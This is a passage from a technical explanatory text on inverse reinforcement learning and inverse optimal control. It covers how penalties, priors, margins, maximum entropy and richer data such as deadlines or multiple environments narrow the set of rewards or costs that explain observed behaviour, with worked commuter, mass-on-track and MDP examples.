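The aim is for h to absorb the shaping and for g to be the reward that transfers. Kang shows that g equals the true reward up to a constant when the true reward depends only on the state, each action has a deterministic outcome, the possible transitions link the states closely enough, and training reaches its exact optimum. If g may depend on the action, the full ambiguity returns. If outcomes are random, the method needs further conditions on the transition probabilities, which training can't enforce.

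The limit on g replaces the reference-action convention with the assumption that actions have no cost of their own. In the closed-road example this assumption is false, since going costs 1, but the other conditions on the environment hold. A state-only reward requires the reward for going to equal r₀. The formula for the observed behaviour then gives r₁ − r₀ = 8/9, so state 1 appears slightly less rewarding than it is and going appears to have no cost. After the closure, this reward makes going and staying equally good, so a soft-optimal agent would try the road on half of its steps. It would do so on 27% of its steps under the true reward, and on 99.97% under the reward inferred with the reference-action convention.

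## Choosing one cost by a penalty or a prior

Many costs often still fit the behaviour after conventions fix the scale and reference points. For the mass on a track, fixing the effort weight at 1 still allows Q₁₂ to take any value from −1.41 to 1.41. Researchers usually choose the cost that fits the behaviour with the smallest penalty, such as distance from an earlier estimate. They have to base the penalty on something other than the behaviour, since all the candidates fit the behaviour equally well.

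### The smallest change to an earlier estimate

Burton and Toint write c̄ᵢ for the planners' estimate of what stretch i of the road network costs a driver. They look for new costs cᵢ that minimize

½ Σ (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ)²,

on the conditions that no cost is negative and that no alternative to an observed route is cheaper than that route. All of these conditions are linear in the costs. The costs that fit therefore form a convex set, which contains exactly one point closest to the estimate.

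The number of alternative routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the algorithm doesn't list them all. It computes the cheapest routes under the estimated costs, adds a constraint wherever an observed route costs more than an alternative, solves the problem again, and repeats until no conflict is left. In one of their examples, part of an observed route has three stretches with costs of 5, 12 and 13, for a total of 30, while another way between the same two points has costs of 2, 3 and 7, for a total of 12. If this were the only conflict, the smallest change would be to lower each cost on the observed part by 3 and raise each of the others by 3, which brings both totals to 21.

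Ahuja and Orlin minimize Σ wⱼ|dⱼ − cⱼ| instead, where c is the estimate, d the new cost vector and wⱼ a weight that can express how far the analyst trusts each estimate. With absolute values in place of squares, the inverse of a linear program is again a linear program. Suppose planners put the commuter's cost at 40 for the motorway and 30 for the back road. The commuter takes the motorway, so the true costs must satisfy 0 ≤ d₁ ≤ d₂, and the estimate (40, 30) does not. Let π be the price on the constraint that the commuter makes at least one trip. The road in use must cost exactly π. The unused road must cost at least π, so its estimate has to change only if it is below π. The total change is therefore

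w₁|40 − π| + w₂ max(0, π − 30).

With equal weights, every π from 30 to 40 gives a total of 10, so all answers from (30, 30) to (40, 40) are equally good. If the analyst trusts the motorway estimate twice as much, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the total is 50 − π over this range and the best answer is (40, 40), which changes only the back-road estimate. Ahuja and Orlin also study a version that minimizes the largest single change. It gives (35, 35), the same answer that Burton and Toint get with squares.

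All of these answers make the two roads equally costly. When the estimate conflicts with the behaviour, the nearest cost that fits always lies on the boundary of the set of such costs, where the observed choice ties with an alternative. The method then infers that a commuter is indifferent between the two roads, even if they have taken the motorway a thousand times. If the estimate agrees with the behaviour, the method returns it unchanged, however many other costs fit, so it returns a cost of zero for every road if that was the estimate.

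Closeness to an earlier estimate is still a standard criterion. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) uses it to judge its answers to inverse problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### A prior over costs

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior probability for each possible reward. The analyst multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed behaviour under that reward, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is a posterior distribution over rewards.

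Suppose we assume only that the agent acts optimally. The data then rule out the costs that don't fit and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on the planners' estimates, with the same spread for each road, the most probable remaining cost is the one that Burton and Toint's method returns, because the logarithm of the normal density falls with the squared distance from the centre. If the logarithm of the prior falls with the absolute distance instead, the most probable remaining cost is the one that Ahuja and Orlin's method returns.

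The match holds only for the most probable cost. With a standard deviation of 5 around the estimates of 40 and 30, the most probable costs are (35, 35), but the posterior average is about (33.4, 36.6), which makes the motorway the better road. A Bayesian analyst can also report how uncertain the answer is, but certainty can come from the prior alone. For example, a normal prior on Q₁₂ with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 leads to a 95% posterior range of about 0.8 to 1.2, whether the recording lasts a second or a year.

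### The largest gap

Ng and Russell went in the opposite direction. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they suggest choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from its competitors. For each state, their linear program takes the value of the observed action and subtracts the value of the second-best one. It then maximizes

Σ [Qπ(s, π(s)) − max over a ≠ π(s) of Qπ(s, a)] − λ Σ |R(s)|,

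where Qπ(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and following the observed policy afterwards. The reward must satisfy the inequalities that make the policy optimal, and no reward may exceed a chosen limit in size. Without a limit or a penalty, doubling all the rewards would double the gap, and the program would have no best answer. The second sum is an L1 penalty, which tends to make many of the rewards exactly zero. A larger λ leads to simpler rewards, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

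In the house with a hall and a kitchen, take the agent that goes to the kitchen and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the gap in each room is 0.9 times the kitchen's reward minus the hall's, so the program maximizes

1.8(R_kitchen − R_hall) − λ(|R_kitchen| + |R_hall|).

If rewards are limited to between −1 and 1, any λ below 1.8 gives 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall, and any λ above 1.8 gives 0 for both. The original rewards of 1 and 0 are an answer only at λ = 1.8, where they tie with every other pair in which the kitchen's reward is at least 0 and the hall's is at most 0.

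Ng and Russell's program and Ahuja and Orlin's both use linear conditions for optimality and an L1 distance from a prior, which is zero in Ng and Russell's. Ng and Russell's also favours a large gap, which can change the conclusion. If the commuter's costs may lie anywhere between 0 and 50, maximizing the gap gives costs of 0 for the motorway and 50 for the back road, whereas the smallest change from the planners' estimates made the two costs equal. The commuter's choice doesn't favour either result, since it shows only that d₁ is at most d₂.

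Ng and Russell's formulation has the advantage of being convex, unlike most later methods. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) return to it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* for uses where robustness and reproducibility matter, and rewrite it for a standard modelling language.

The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describe a variant that maximizes the gap between the observed policy and the next-best complete policy. With 10 states and 4 actions there are over a million policies, each with its own constraint. To avoid including them all, the method solves the program with a few policies, computes the best policy for the resulting reward, adds it to the list and solves again. Burton and Toint handled their routes in much the same way.

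### Maximum-margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich turned the idea of a gap into a way to train planners from examples. The input is a set of tasks, and as Oh, in *Maximum Margin Planning Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, each task has its own features, a desired trajectory or policy, and a loss that measures how bad it is to do something else. The output is a vector w of weights that turns features into costs. For a single example, the method minimizes

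½|w|² + Cξ

subject to the condition that every alternative costs more than the example by at least its loss, minus ξ. Alternatives that differ more from the example must therefore lose by more. The slack ξ, which can't be negative, allows for examples that no weights can explain, and C sets the price of slack.

The required margin excludes the zero cost and fixes the scale, so the method needs no separate normalization. The penalty on |w| then chooses among the weights that achieve the margin. Suppose the commuter's cost is α per minute plus β per kilometre, and taking the back road has a loss of 1. The back road is 10 minutes longer and 10 km shorter, so without slack the condition is 10α − 10β ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies it is α = 0.05 and β = −0.05, which describes a driver who enjoys each kilometre as much as she dislikes each minute, although nothing in her choice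 suggests this. If the analyst measures distance in miles instead, the same method gives a driver whose enjoyment of a kilometre offsets only 0.39 of a minute. If the analyst forbids negative weights, distance gets a weight of zero.

Margin methods also discard the frequencies of choices. Unless the penalty on the weights is very large, the best trade-off gives the motorway an advantage of exactly 1 and allows slack on the other mornings, whether the commuter takes the motorway on 9 mornings out of 10 or on 6. Fitting a soft-optimal model with σ = 1 would give an advantage of 2.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

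These defects may be minor for planning, because a robot that plans routes as its teacher would is a success even if its costs don't match the teacher's preferences. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) extends the method so that it also builds new features, and applies it to outdoor mobile robots and legged robots.

### Penalties on the regulator's cost

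The inverse LQR problem looks harder than the commuter's, because the Riccati equation contains the product PBR⁻¹BᵀP. But the observer knows the gain K, and the gain formula says that BᵀP = RK. Substituting this turns the product into KᵀRK, and the conditions for optimality become

BᵀP = RK and AᵀP + PA − KᵀRK + Q = 0,

with P and Q positive semidefinite and R positive definite. Both equations are linear in the unknowns P, Q and R.

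In *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (1994), Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues wrote the inverse problem as a set of linear matrix inequalities. Each inequality requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be positive semidefinite, and computers can solve problems with such constraints efficiently. One of the inequalities ensures that any motion the cost ignores dies out by itself. Kalman had solved the problem for one control, and later authors had solved it for several controls with a known R. The matrix inequalities also work when R is unknown.

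These conditions test whether a cost exists and describe all the costs that do, without preferring any of them. To get a single cost, the analyst has to add something to minimize or maximize. For the mass on the track, where Q₁₁ = 1, Q₂₂ = 2 and P₁₁ = 2 − Q₁₂, the answer depends on what that is:

| Selection rule | Q₁₂ |
|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared entries of Q | 0 |
| Smallest squared distance from a prior Q with Q₁₂ = 1 | 1 |
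| Largest trace of P | −1.41 |
| Smallest sum of squared entries of Q, for a different description of the state | 1.41 |

All four costs produce the same control law. The first rule returns Q₁₂ = 0 because that minimizes the sum of squares, 5 + 2Q₁₂². The second returns the value in its prior, if that value is allowed.

With the third rule, a preference can enter unnoticed. In the forward problem, where Q is known, maximizing the trace of P (the sum of its diagonal entries) is a standard way to find the right P. One of the programs in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* keeps this objective while Q is also unknown. For the mass on the track, the same objective would select the cost with the most negative Q₁₂, under which starting away from the target has the highest cost.

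In the last row, the analyst describes the mass by its present position and the position it would reach one time unit later if no force acted, which is x₁ + x₂. These contain the same information as position and velocity, but the sum of squared entries is now 6Q₁₂² − 20Q₁₂ + 21, which is smallest at the upper end of the allowed range. Which cost is smallest therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

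For many purposes, it doesn't matter which of these costs we choose. A heavier mass or friction on the track would change the best control law, but all four costs would still give the same law, because velocity would still be the rate of change of position. They would give different laws if the controller could also move the track.

### When no cost fits exactly

Real behaviour rarely satisfies the conditions for optimality exactly. In *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd estimate an objective from choices that may be only nearly optimal, made under several circumstances. They write the objective as a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance. At an exact optimum, certain expressions in the weights and the constraints' Lagrange multipliers equal zero. The method chooses weights and multipliers that bring these expressions, called residuals, as close to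 zero as possible.

Suppose a household buys 1 unit of a good at a price of 6, 2 units at a price of 5 and 3 units at a price of 1. Let x units be worth bx − ½cx² to it. At the best purchase, the marginal value b − cx equals the price, so the residual is the difference between the two. The sum of squared residuals is smallest for b = 9 and c = 2.5, which gives marginal values of 6.5, 4 and 1.5. The household therefore seems to have overpaid by 1 for its last unit at the middle price, and to have bought slightly too little at the other two. Prices enter the objective with a fixed weight of 1, so the objective cannot be zero everywhere.

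Small residuals don't guarantee accurate predictions. At a price of 5, the fitted objective predicts a purchase of 1.6 units, 0.4 below the observed 2. If c were 0.1, the same residual of 1 would mean a miss of 10 units, because the household would hardly care how much it bought. Town and colleagues' method for aircraft-like systems also uses residuals, so this warning applies to it too. The slack in maximum-margin planning is only loosely related to these residuals, since it measures how much an example's total cost exceeds that of its rivals after accounting for the margin.

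*Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies such a relaxation to the LQR problem when the expert's gain is estimated from recordings by least squares. If the estimate is off, there may be no P and Q that satisfy both the Riccati equation and the gain condition exactly. One program therefore minimizes the squared errors in both conditions. Another keeps the Riccati equation exact, so that its answer always belongs to an actual LQR problem, and minimizes only the squared error in the gain condition.

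A scalar plant shows how the second program can bias the recovered cost. For x' = x + u with R = 1, a gain of k requires q = k(k − 2), and no non-negative q explains a gain below 2. If the estimated gain is 1.9, the program moves it to 2, the nearest gain that an allowed cost explains, and returns q = 0. It leaves an estimate of 2.1 unchanged and returns q = 0.21. Suppose the expert's gain is exactly 2, so the true q is 0, and the estimates are equally often too low and too high by 0.1. The recovered q then averages about 0.1 because the program corrects only the low estimates.

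The 2026 paper tests its programs in simulation on a power system with three state variables. It reports the error in the recovered gain for estimates of different quality:

| Error in the estimated gain | Exact conditions | Both conditions relaxed | Only the gain condition relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00002 |
| 2.5 | no solution | 3.02 | 1.57 |

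Relaxing both conditions added no error as long as the exact program had a solution. The tiny errors in the last column probably measure the new controller's distance from the estimated gain rather than from the expert's true gain, because the estimate is itself off by 0.1 or 0.5. In the bottom row, only the relaxed programs give an answer, but the expert's gain has a size of only about 1.8, so a controller that did nothing would have an error of that size. The exact program's failure was informative because it showed that no standard cost explains the estimate.

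Another way to find a cost that fits is to allow a wider class of costs. For plants that differ from the expert's, the paper adds a product of state and control to the cost. Its method then matches the target gain to within 0.000002, while an earlier method without this term misses it by 10.8. The paper also proves that every stabilizing gain is optimal for some cost in this wider class, so a perfect fit is guaranteed, as with Kreindler and Jameson's cross terms.

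### Maximum entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008 to address the same ambiguity, but their criterion applies to behaviour instead of costs. The input is the average of each feature over the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories have these averages, and the method selects the one with the highest entropy, the most random one. This distribution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(−cost), where the cost is a weighted sum of the features. The weights are the multipliers that enforce the averages, so finding the distribution also gives the weights.

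Suppose a commuter can take the motorway in 25 minutes, the back road in 35 or the town road in 40, and an observer knows only that the average trip takes 28 minutes. Using the motorway on 70% of mornings and the back road on the rest gives this average, and so does using the motorway on 80% and the town road on the rest. The distribution with the most entropy among those with this average is about 74% motorway, 17% back road and 8% town road, and the corresponding cost is 0.145 per minute.

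Maximizing entropy has the same structure as Burton and Toint's problem, with a distribution over routes in place of a vector of costs. It means finding the distribution closest to uniform, as measured by relative entropy, among those that fit the averages. The uniform distribution is thus a prior, and like other priors it depends on how the analyst describes the problem. If the back road has two equally fast variants and the analyst counts them as separate routes, the same average of 28 minutes implies a cost of 0.18 per minute instead of 0.145.

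The smallest-change and largest-gap rules choose among costs under which the observed behaviour is strictly optimal, whereas maximum entropy assumes soft-optimal behaviour. Maximum entropy therefore fails when the agent never makes a mistake. If the average trip takes exactly 25 minutes, no finite cost per minute is high enough to reproduce that average, and the analyst still needs a penalty or a prior on the weights.

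Maximum entropy doesn't always select a single cost either. If only the motorway and the back road are available, a cost of 0.2 per minute and nothing per kilometre fits the same behaviour as a cost of 0.25 per minute and 0.05 per kilometre. The method determines the behaviour but not any difference between costs that amounts to potential shaping, such as Q₁₂.

When outcomes are random, researchers use a version called maximum causal entropy, in which the agent's choices can depend only on what it has seen so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of IRL. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) replaces the entropy with other convex functions of the policy. The aim is to rule out constant rewards as explanations of the expert's behaviour, though entropy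 already does this unless the expert acts uniformly at random.

### What a penalty is good for

The best argument for penalties is that, without them, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimated weights. Suppose an observer wants to estimate the weights a commuter gives to each minute (α) and each kilometre (β) from choices within two pairs of roads. In both pairs the slower road takes 10 minutes more, but it is 10 km shorter in the first pair and 9 km shorter in the second. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, a soft-optimal commuter with σ = 1 takes the faster road on 81.8% of mornings in the first pair and 82.5% in the second. These two shares determine both weights. But if the observer records 81.0% instead of 82.5%, the estimates become α = 0.1 and β = −0.05, and the commuter appears to prefer driving farther.

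A penalty makes the estimates much steadier. Let the observer minimize the squared errors in the two advantages (the logarithms of the odds) plus the squared distance of the weights from some centre. The results with exact shares, and the effect of an error of 0.1 in the second advantage, are:

| Method | α | β | Change in β caused by the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
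| Penalty centred on zero | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Penalty centred on α = 0.25, β = 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Both penalties reduce the effect of noise to a fifth. Centring the penalty on a reasonable prior estimate also keeps the result close to the truth, while centring it on zero gives an equally stable result with the wrong sign for β. Stability is a good reason to use a penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty has the right centre.

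In the applications that led operations researchers to the smallest-change rule, the centre is an informed estimate. Geologists know something about the rock before an earthquake, and planners have measured their roads, so with only a few observations it is sensible to change those estimates as little as possible. In IRL the centre is usually zero, which is seldom anyone's estimate of what a person wants.

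A penalty can also be used to find a cost that works well on many slightly different plants, even if it doesn't describe the expert. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this by minimizing the average mismatch between the plants' controlled motion and the expert's. The expert's cost gives each of the three state variables a weight of 1, while the learned cost gives them weights of 3.1, 1.2 and 7.5 and includes several product terms. In simulation, controllers based on the learned cost had less variable responses than those based on the expert's cost, although their average response was slightly worse at the level of disturbance used in training. An engineer may well prefer the learned cost, but its weight of 7.5 doesn't show how much the expert cared about the third variable.

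An analyst can check how much of an estimate comes from the penalty by moving the penalty's centre and fitting again. In the example with two pairs of roads, raising the centre for β by 0.1 raises the estimate by about 0.04, so the data and the prior both contribute. For the mass on the track, moving the centre for Q₁₂ from 1 to 1.1 moves the estimate of Q₁₂ from 1 to 1.1, while Q₁₁ and Q₂₂ do not change.

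## What data can narrow the set of costs

A longer recording of the mass on the track would not have revealed Q₁₂, but it would help an observer who is unsure of the gain because of a noisy sensor. Before collecting more data, it therefore helps to know whether more of the same kind will reduce the uncertainty or whether that requires a change in the situation, such as a new deadline, plant or set of roads.

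### A recording that shows only one direction

Suppose the mass starts at a distance of 1 from the target, moving towards it at a speed of 1, and the controller follows u = −x₁ − 2x₂. Position and velocity then shrink together,

(x₁, x₂) = e⁻ᵗ(1, −1),

and the force is e⁻ᵗ. From this start, the law u = −2x₁ − 3x₂ produces exactly the same motion and the same force. If Q₁₂ = 0 and R = 1, the gains (1, 2) are optimal for the cost x₁² + 2x₂² + u², while the gains (2, 3) are optimal for 4x₁² + 5x₂² + u².

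For any positive g, the law u = −x₂ − g(x₁ + x₂) also matches the recording, and it is optimal for the cost g²x₁² + (g² + 1)x₂² + u². The observer can't find g, even by sampling more often, because x₁ + x₂ is zero throughout the recording. Watching the mass start from rest at a distance of 1 would reveal g, since the initial force is then −g.

Control engineers call the missing property excitation. A trajectory has to cover enough directions of the state space for the data to determine the unknowns. A small component in a new direction helps little if the sensor is noisy. If the mass starts with a velocity of −0.9 instead of −1, the initial force is 0.8 for g = 1 and 0.7 for g = 2, so a measurement error of 0.1 can hide the difference.

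Town and colleagues' real-time method, which estimates the whole cost and not just the gain, requires more than this. The sampled states must span the state space, and the vectors of their products (x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² for the mass on the track) must span the space of such vectors. This second condition is needed because an error in the Riccati equation appears in the data as xᵀMx for some symmetric matrix M. To conclude that M is zero, the observer needs samples in at least three directions for two state variables, and in at least 55 for ten. The algorithm can check both conditions as it runs. It stores a limited number of samples and replaces an old one whenever a new one would make the equations less sensitive to small errors.

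Even with good excitation, the data determine the cost only up to equivalence, because the equivalence theorem for a single plant leaves Q₁₂ free when the observer knows the plant and the gain.

### What a deadline reveals

A controller's gain is constant if the task has no end time, but if the task ends at a fixed time, the gain changes as the end approaches. Yu and colleagues use these changes to recover both the cost and an unknown plant.

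Suppose an observer knows neither a nor b in the plant x' = ax + bu. Under the law u = −kx, the state changes at the rate (a − bk)x. If the gain k is always 1 and the state changes at the rate −x, the observer learns only that a − b = −1, which is true for a = 0 and b = 1 but also for a = 1 and b = 2.

Now suppose the true plant is x' = u, the cost is x² + u², and the run ends at a fixed time with no terminal cost. The best gain is then the hyperbolic tangent of the time left, which is 0.76 one time unit before the end and 0 at the end. The state changes at the rate −0.76x at the first of these times and does not change at the second. A plant of the form x' = ax + bu matches both rates only if a = 0 and b = 1. With several controls, the gain has to vary in every control direction for the recording to determine the plant. Yu and colleagues measure this variation with an index and prove that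 when it is zero, other plants fit the recording equally well.

Data from tasks with a deadline can also reveal Q₁₂. With unlimited time, the term 2Q₁₂x₁x₂ adds up to a constant because the mass always ends at the target. With a deadline, the mass usually stops short of the target, and the term also adds Q₁₂ times the square of the remaining distance. An agent with a positive Q₁₂ therefore tries harder to finish close to the target. For Q₁₁ = 1, Q₂₂ = 2 and no terminal cost, the gain on position 0.1 time units before the end is about 0.10 if Q₁₂ = 1 and 0.005 if Q₁₂ = 0.

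But a separate terminal cost on the final state would have the same effect. Yu and colleagues prove that if the plant has fewer controls than state variables and the terminal cost is unknown, a change in Q can offset a change in the terminal cost, so Q is ambiguous again. They avoid this by assuming that the terminal cost is a known multiple of xᵀQx. An observer can therefore use a deadline to identify the cost only if they already know something about how the agent values the final state.

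Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for soft-optimal agents in an MDP with a fixed number of steps. They assume that the reward for each state and action is the same at every step and that the observer knows the final reward. Suppose an agent in the house with a hall and a kitchen starts in the hall and has two steps, with no reward afterwards. At the last step, only immediate rewards matter, so the agent's choices show how the rewards for staying and moving compare within each room. Its choice at the first step also depends on how good it is to be in each room for the last step, which shows how the two rooms compare. The observer can therefore recover all four rewards up to a constant. For this to work in a larger MDP, the agent must be able to reach every state in time, and its possible plans must differ enough in how long they spend in each state.

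Yu and colleagues tested their method in simulation on two masses connected by springs and dampers. The signal in the recordings was 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 30 to 1,000 reduced the squared error in the plant from 0.045 to 0.016 and in the cost from 0.064 to 0.016. The improvement is modest for 33 times as much data, probably because the method's smoothing and sampling cause errors that extra demonstrations don't remove.

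Yu and colleagues then deliberately made the data less informative, using another plant with four state variables. In one test, the observer saw only the first 0.2 seconds of eight 4-second demonstrations with small initial displacements. The gain hardly changes that far from the deadline, and the average squared error rose to 2.0 for the plant and 0.68 for the cost. In another test, the observer had full recordings but used only the first 3% of each to estimate the cost. The plant error stayed at 0.066, while the cost error rose sharply. In both tests, the index for the affected stage was low. An engineer could have seen this from the data without knowing the true cost. They conclude that the remedy in such cases is to collect different data, for example by keeping more of the end of each run, rather than tuning the software.

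### Controllers that keep replanning

Many controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the first action, and then plan again. Because the deadline moves back at every step, the gain stays constant and the observer loses the information that a fixed deadline would provide. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) works out what an observer who knows the plant and the number of steps can still learn about such a controller's cost.

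With n state variables, m controls and a purely quadratic cost, the controller's behaviour is described by a gain matrix with mn entries, so it can determine at most mn unknown weights, however long the recording. The number of observations sets another limit, since each provides only m numbers. Adding linear terms to the cost, such as a preference for a certain position, gives the control law a constant part and raises the first limit from mn to m(n + 1).

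A new observation without noise adds no information if its state is a linear combination of states already seen. For the mass that starts at (1, −1), every later state is a multiple of the first, so the first sample contains all the information. For the same reason, all costs that fit the data predict the same action at every linear combination of the observed states. Elsewhere, their predictions can differ, at most in proportion to the distance from those combinations. If the cost has linear terms, these results hold only for combinations whose coefficients add up to 1. If the sensor is noisy, repeated visits to the same states improve the estimate, but only in the directions those states cover.

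Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a discrete-time plant much like the mass on the track. The observer knows R and wants the three distinct entries of Q, but the gain has only two entries, so the data can't determine Q. From eight observations of a controller that plans 10 steps ahead, their method found a Q that differed from the true one by 0.24. For a controller that still plans 10 steps ahead, any Q that fits exactly would predict every action correctly, because the observed states cover the whole plane. They instead tested predictions for shorter plans:

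| Method | Average error, 4 steps | Average error, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred cost, solved again for the new plan length | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Control law fitted directly to the data | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The inferred cost does much better than the copied control law, which can't adapt to the new plan length. The inferred cost still leads to errors because costs that produce the same behaviour with 10-step plans can produce different behaviour with shorter ones. Recordings of the controller at one of these shorter lengths would therefore help narrow down Q.

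### How quickly more demonstrations help

In IRL, the counterpart of excitation is coverage. Rewards in places the agent can't reach, such as a sealed cellar, remain undetermined. The observer learns slowly about places the agent can reach but rarely visits, and about actions it rarely takes.

If the motorway is better by 2, a soft-optimal commuter with σ = 1 takes it on 88% of mornings. After 100 mornings, an observer can estimate this advantage with a standard error of about 0.31, and after 400 mornings with about half that. But if the motorway is better by 10, the commuter takes the back road only about once in 22,000 mornings. In a record of 1,000 mornings, the observer will probably see only the motorway, and so can't distinguish an advantage of 10 from one of 20.

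Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the reward weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also prove that, when outcomes are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Earlier guarantees either gave a slower rate of 1/√n for how well the reward explains the behaviour, or required the expert to visit every state often enough.

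The new result avoids that requirement by weighting the error in each direction by the curvature of the fitting criterion, which measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward in that direction. For the commuter, the curvature is p(1 − p)/σ, where p is the probability of taking the motorway. The squared error multiplied by this curvature is about σ/n, whatever the advantage is. If p is almost 1, the curvature is tiny, so the weighted error can be small even when the error in the advantage itself is very large.

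Where the curvature is zero, more demonstrations do not help. For example, however many times a commuter chooses between the motorway and the back road, the choices reveal only the difference between the commuter's cost per minute and cost per kilometre. The theorem either excludes such cases by assumption or applies only to the part of the reward that the data can determine.

IRL has a statistical advantage over copying the policy directly when a few weights describe the reward but no short formula describes the policy. If the policy has an equally simple formula, copying it achieves the same fast rate. If no reward in the chosen class is correct, the estimate converges to the best-fitting reward in that class, which may not be close to the agent's objective.

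### Many observations of one decision

Operations researchers often have repeated measurements of a single decision, such as a patient's food diary over several months. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) assumes that the true decision solves the same linear program every time and that the entries differ only because of noise. Standard methods fit a separate optimal decision to each entry, so the optimization problem grows with the number of entries. Pooled inverse optimization fits one decision to all of them. In a test with 50 variables and 10,000 observations, the pooled method took a median of 8 milliseconds when fit was measured by squared error, while a standard formulation reached its time limit with 100 observations.

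More entries make the estimated decision more accurate. If an entry typically differs from the true decision by an amount s, the expected error after K entries is at most 2s/√K, so 100 entries reduce it to a fifth of s or less. A rounding step then finds the exact corner of the feasible set where the decision lies, with a probability that approaches 1 as K grows. (If the feasible set is bounded, the best decision is a single corner for almost every cost vector.)

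But the costs that explain this corner form a full-dimensional cone, and further entries do not change it. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore report the whole cone instead of a single cost. For the commuter who takes the motorway, this cone is the wedge 0 ≤ d₁ ≤ d₂.

Similar data lead to a different conclusion under the soft-optimal model. If a record shows the motorway on 88% of mornings, the model assumes that the other 12% also reflect the commuter's preferences, so the percentages can be used to calculate how much better the motorway is. But if those 12% are recording errors, they contain no information about the costs. The record alone doesn't show which assumption is right, so the extra information in the soft-optimal analysis comes partly from the model.

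### New options for an optimal agent

The set of possible costs shrinks only if the commuter faces different options. Choosing the motorway over the back road showed that w, the cost of a kilometre in minutes, is at most 1. If roadworks elsewhere cut the back road's time from 35 minutes to 30, the commuter will stay on the motorway only if w is at most 0.5. Each well-chosen change halves the range of possible values, and ten of them reduce it to less than 0.001. This works even if the commuter always takes the best road.

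Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a binary search of this sort to MDPs. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of the result, an experimenter who suitably chooses the environments in which the agent acts can determine a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant.

The search requires an experimenter who can create any transition probabilities, which is rarely realistic outside a simulator. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an experimenter who must choose from a limited list of environments. Trying them all provides all the information available, so the practical aim is to get most of it from a few experiments.

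Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers had already used data from several environments, for example in maximum-margin planning, but mainly to imitate behaviour. They add that letting a person interact with a machine to actively clarify the objective doesn't solve the identification problem if the two share only one environment.

### Two environments for a soft-optimal agent

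For a soft-optimal agent, two environments can be enough, because choice frequencies give equations instead of inequalities. Recall the agent that can stay in state 0 or take the road to state 1. With the road open, a discount factor of 0.9 and σ = 1, the observed behaviour implied that

reward for going = 8 + 10r₀ − 9r₁,

where r₀ and r₁ are the rewards for staying in each state. If the observer also sees the agent after the road has closed, it tries to go on 27% of steps. Both actions now lead back to state 0, so the logarithm of the odds, −1, is the reward for going minus r₀. Combining the equations gives r₁ − r₀ = 1, which is correct, and only a constant remains undetermined.

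Watching a less patient agent with the same rewards also works. With the road open and a discount factor of 0.4, the agent's behaviour implies that the reward for going is −1/3 + (5/3)r₀ − (2/3)r₁. Combining this with the equation for the patient agent again gives r₁ − r₀ = 1.

A toll would not help in this way, because the observer can already predict how the agent will respond to a known charge for going. The observer could use the response to test the model, but not to find r₁ − r₀. Changes in the transition probabilities or the discount factor are informative for the same reason they make predictions from a normalized reward unreliable.

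Cao and colleagues prove the general result. If two soft-optimal agents have the same reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the two problems differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this proviso into a test that a computer can carry out. Each agent's behaviour gives a formula for the reward in terms of that agent's value function. Setting the two formulas equal gives linear equations in the two unknown value functions. Their coefficients come from the matrices

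I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a,

where P_a and γ are the transition matrix for action a and the discount factor in one environment, and P̃_a and γ̃ are those in the other. Place the two matrices side by side for each action, then stack the results for all actions. With N states there are 2N unknown values, and one degree of freedom always remains because a constant can be added to the reward. The reward is identifiable up to that constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2N − 1. In the road example, the rank is 3, as required for two states.

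With three environments, the corresponding rank is 3N − 1. Rolland and colleagues also give a simpler test for two discount factors in the same environment. This test is also the condition under which one agent's behaviour determines a state-only reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, there are fewer unknowns, and a similar rank test applies.

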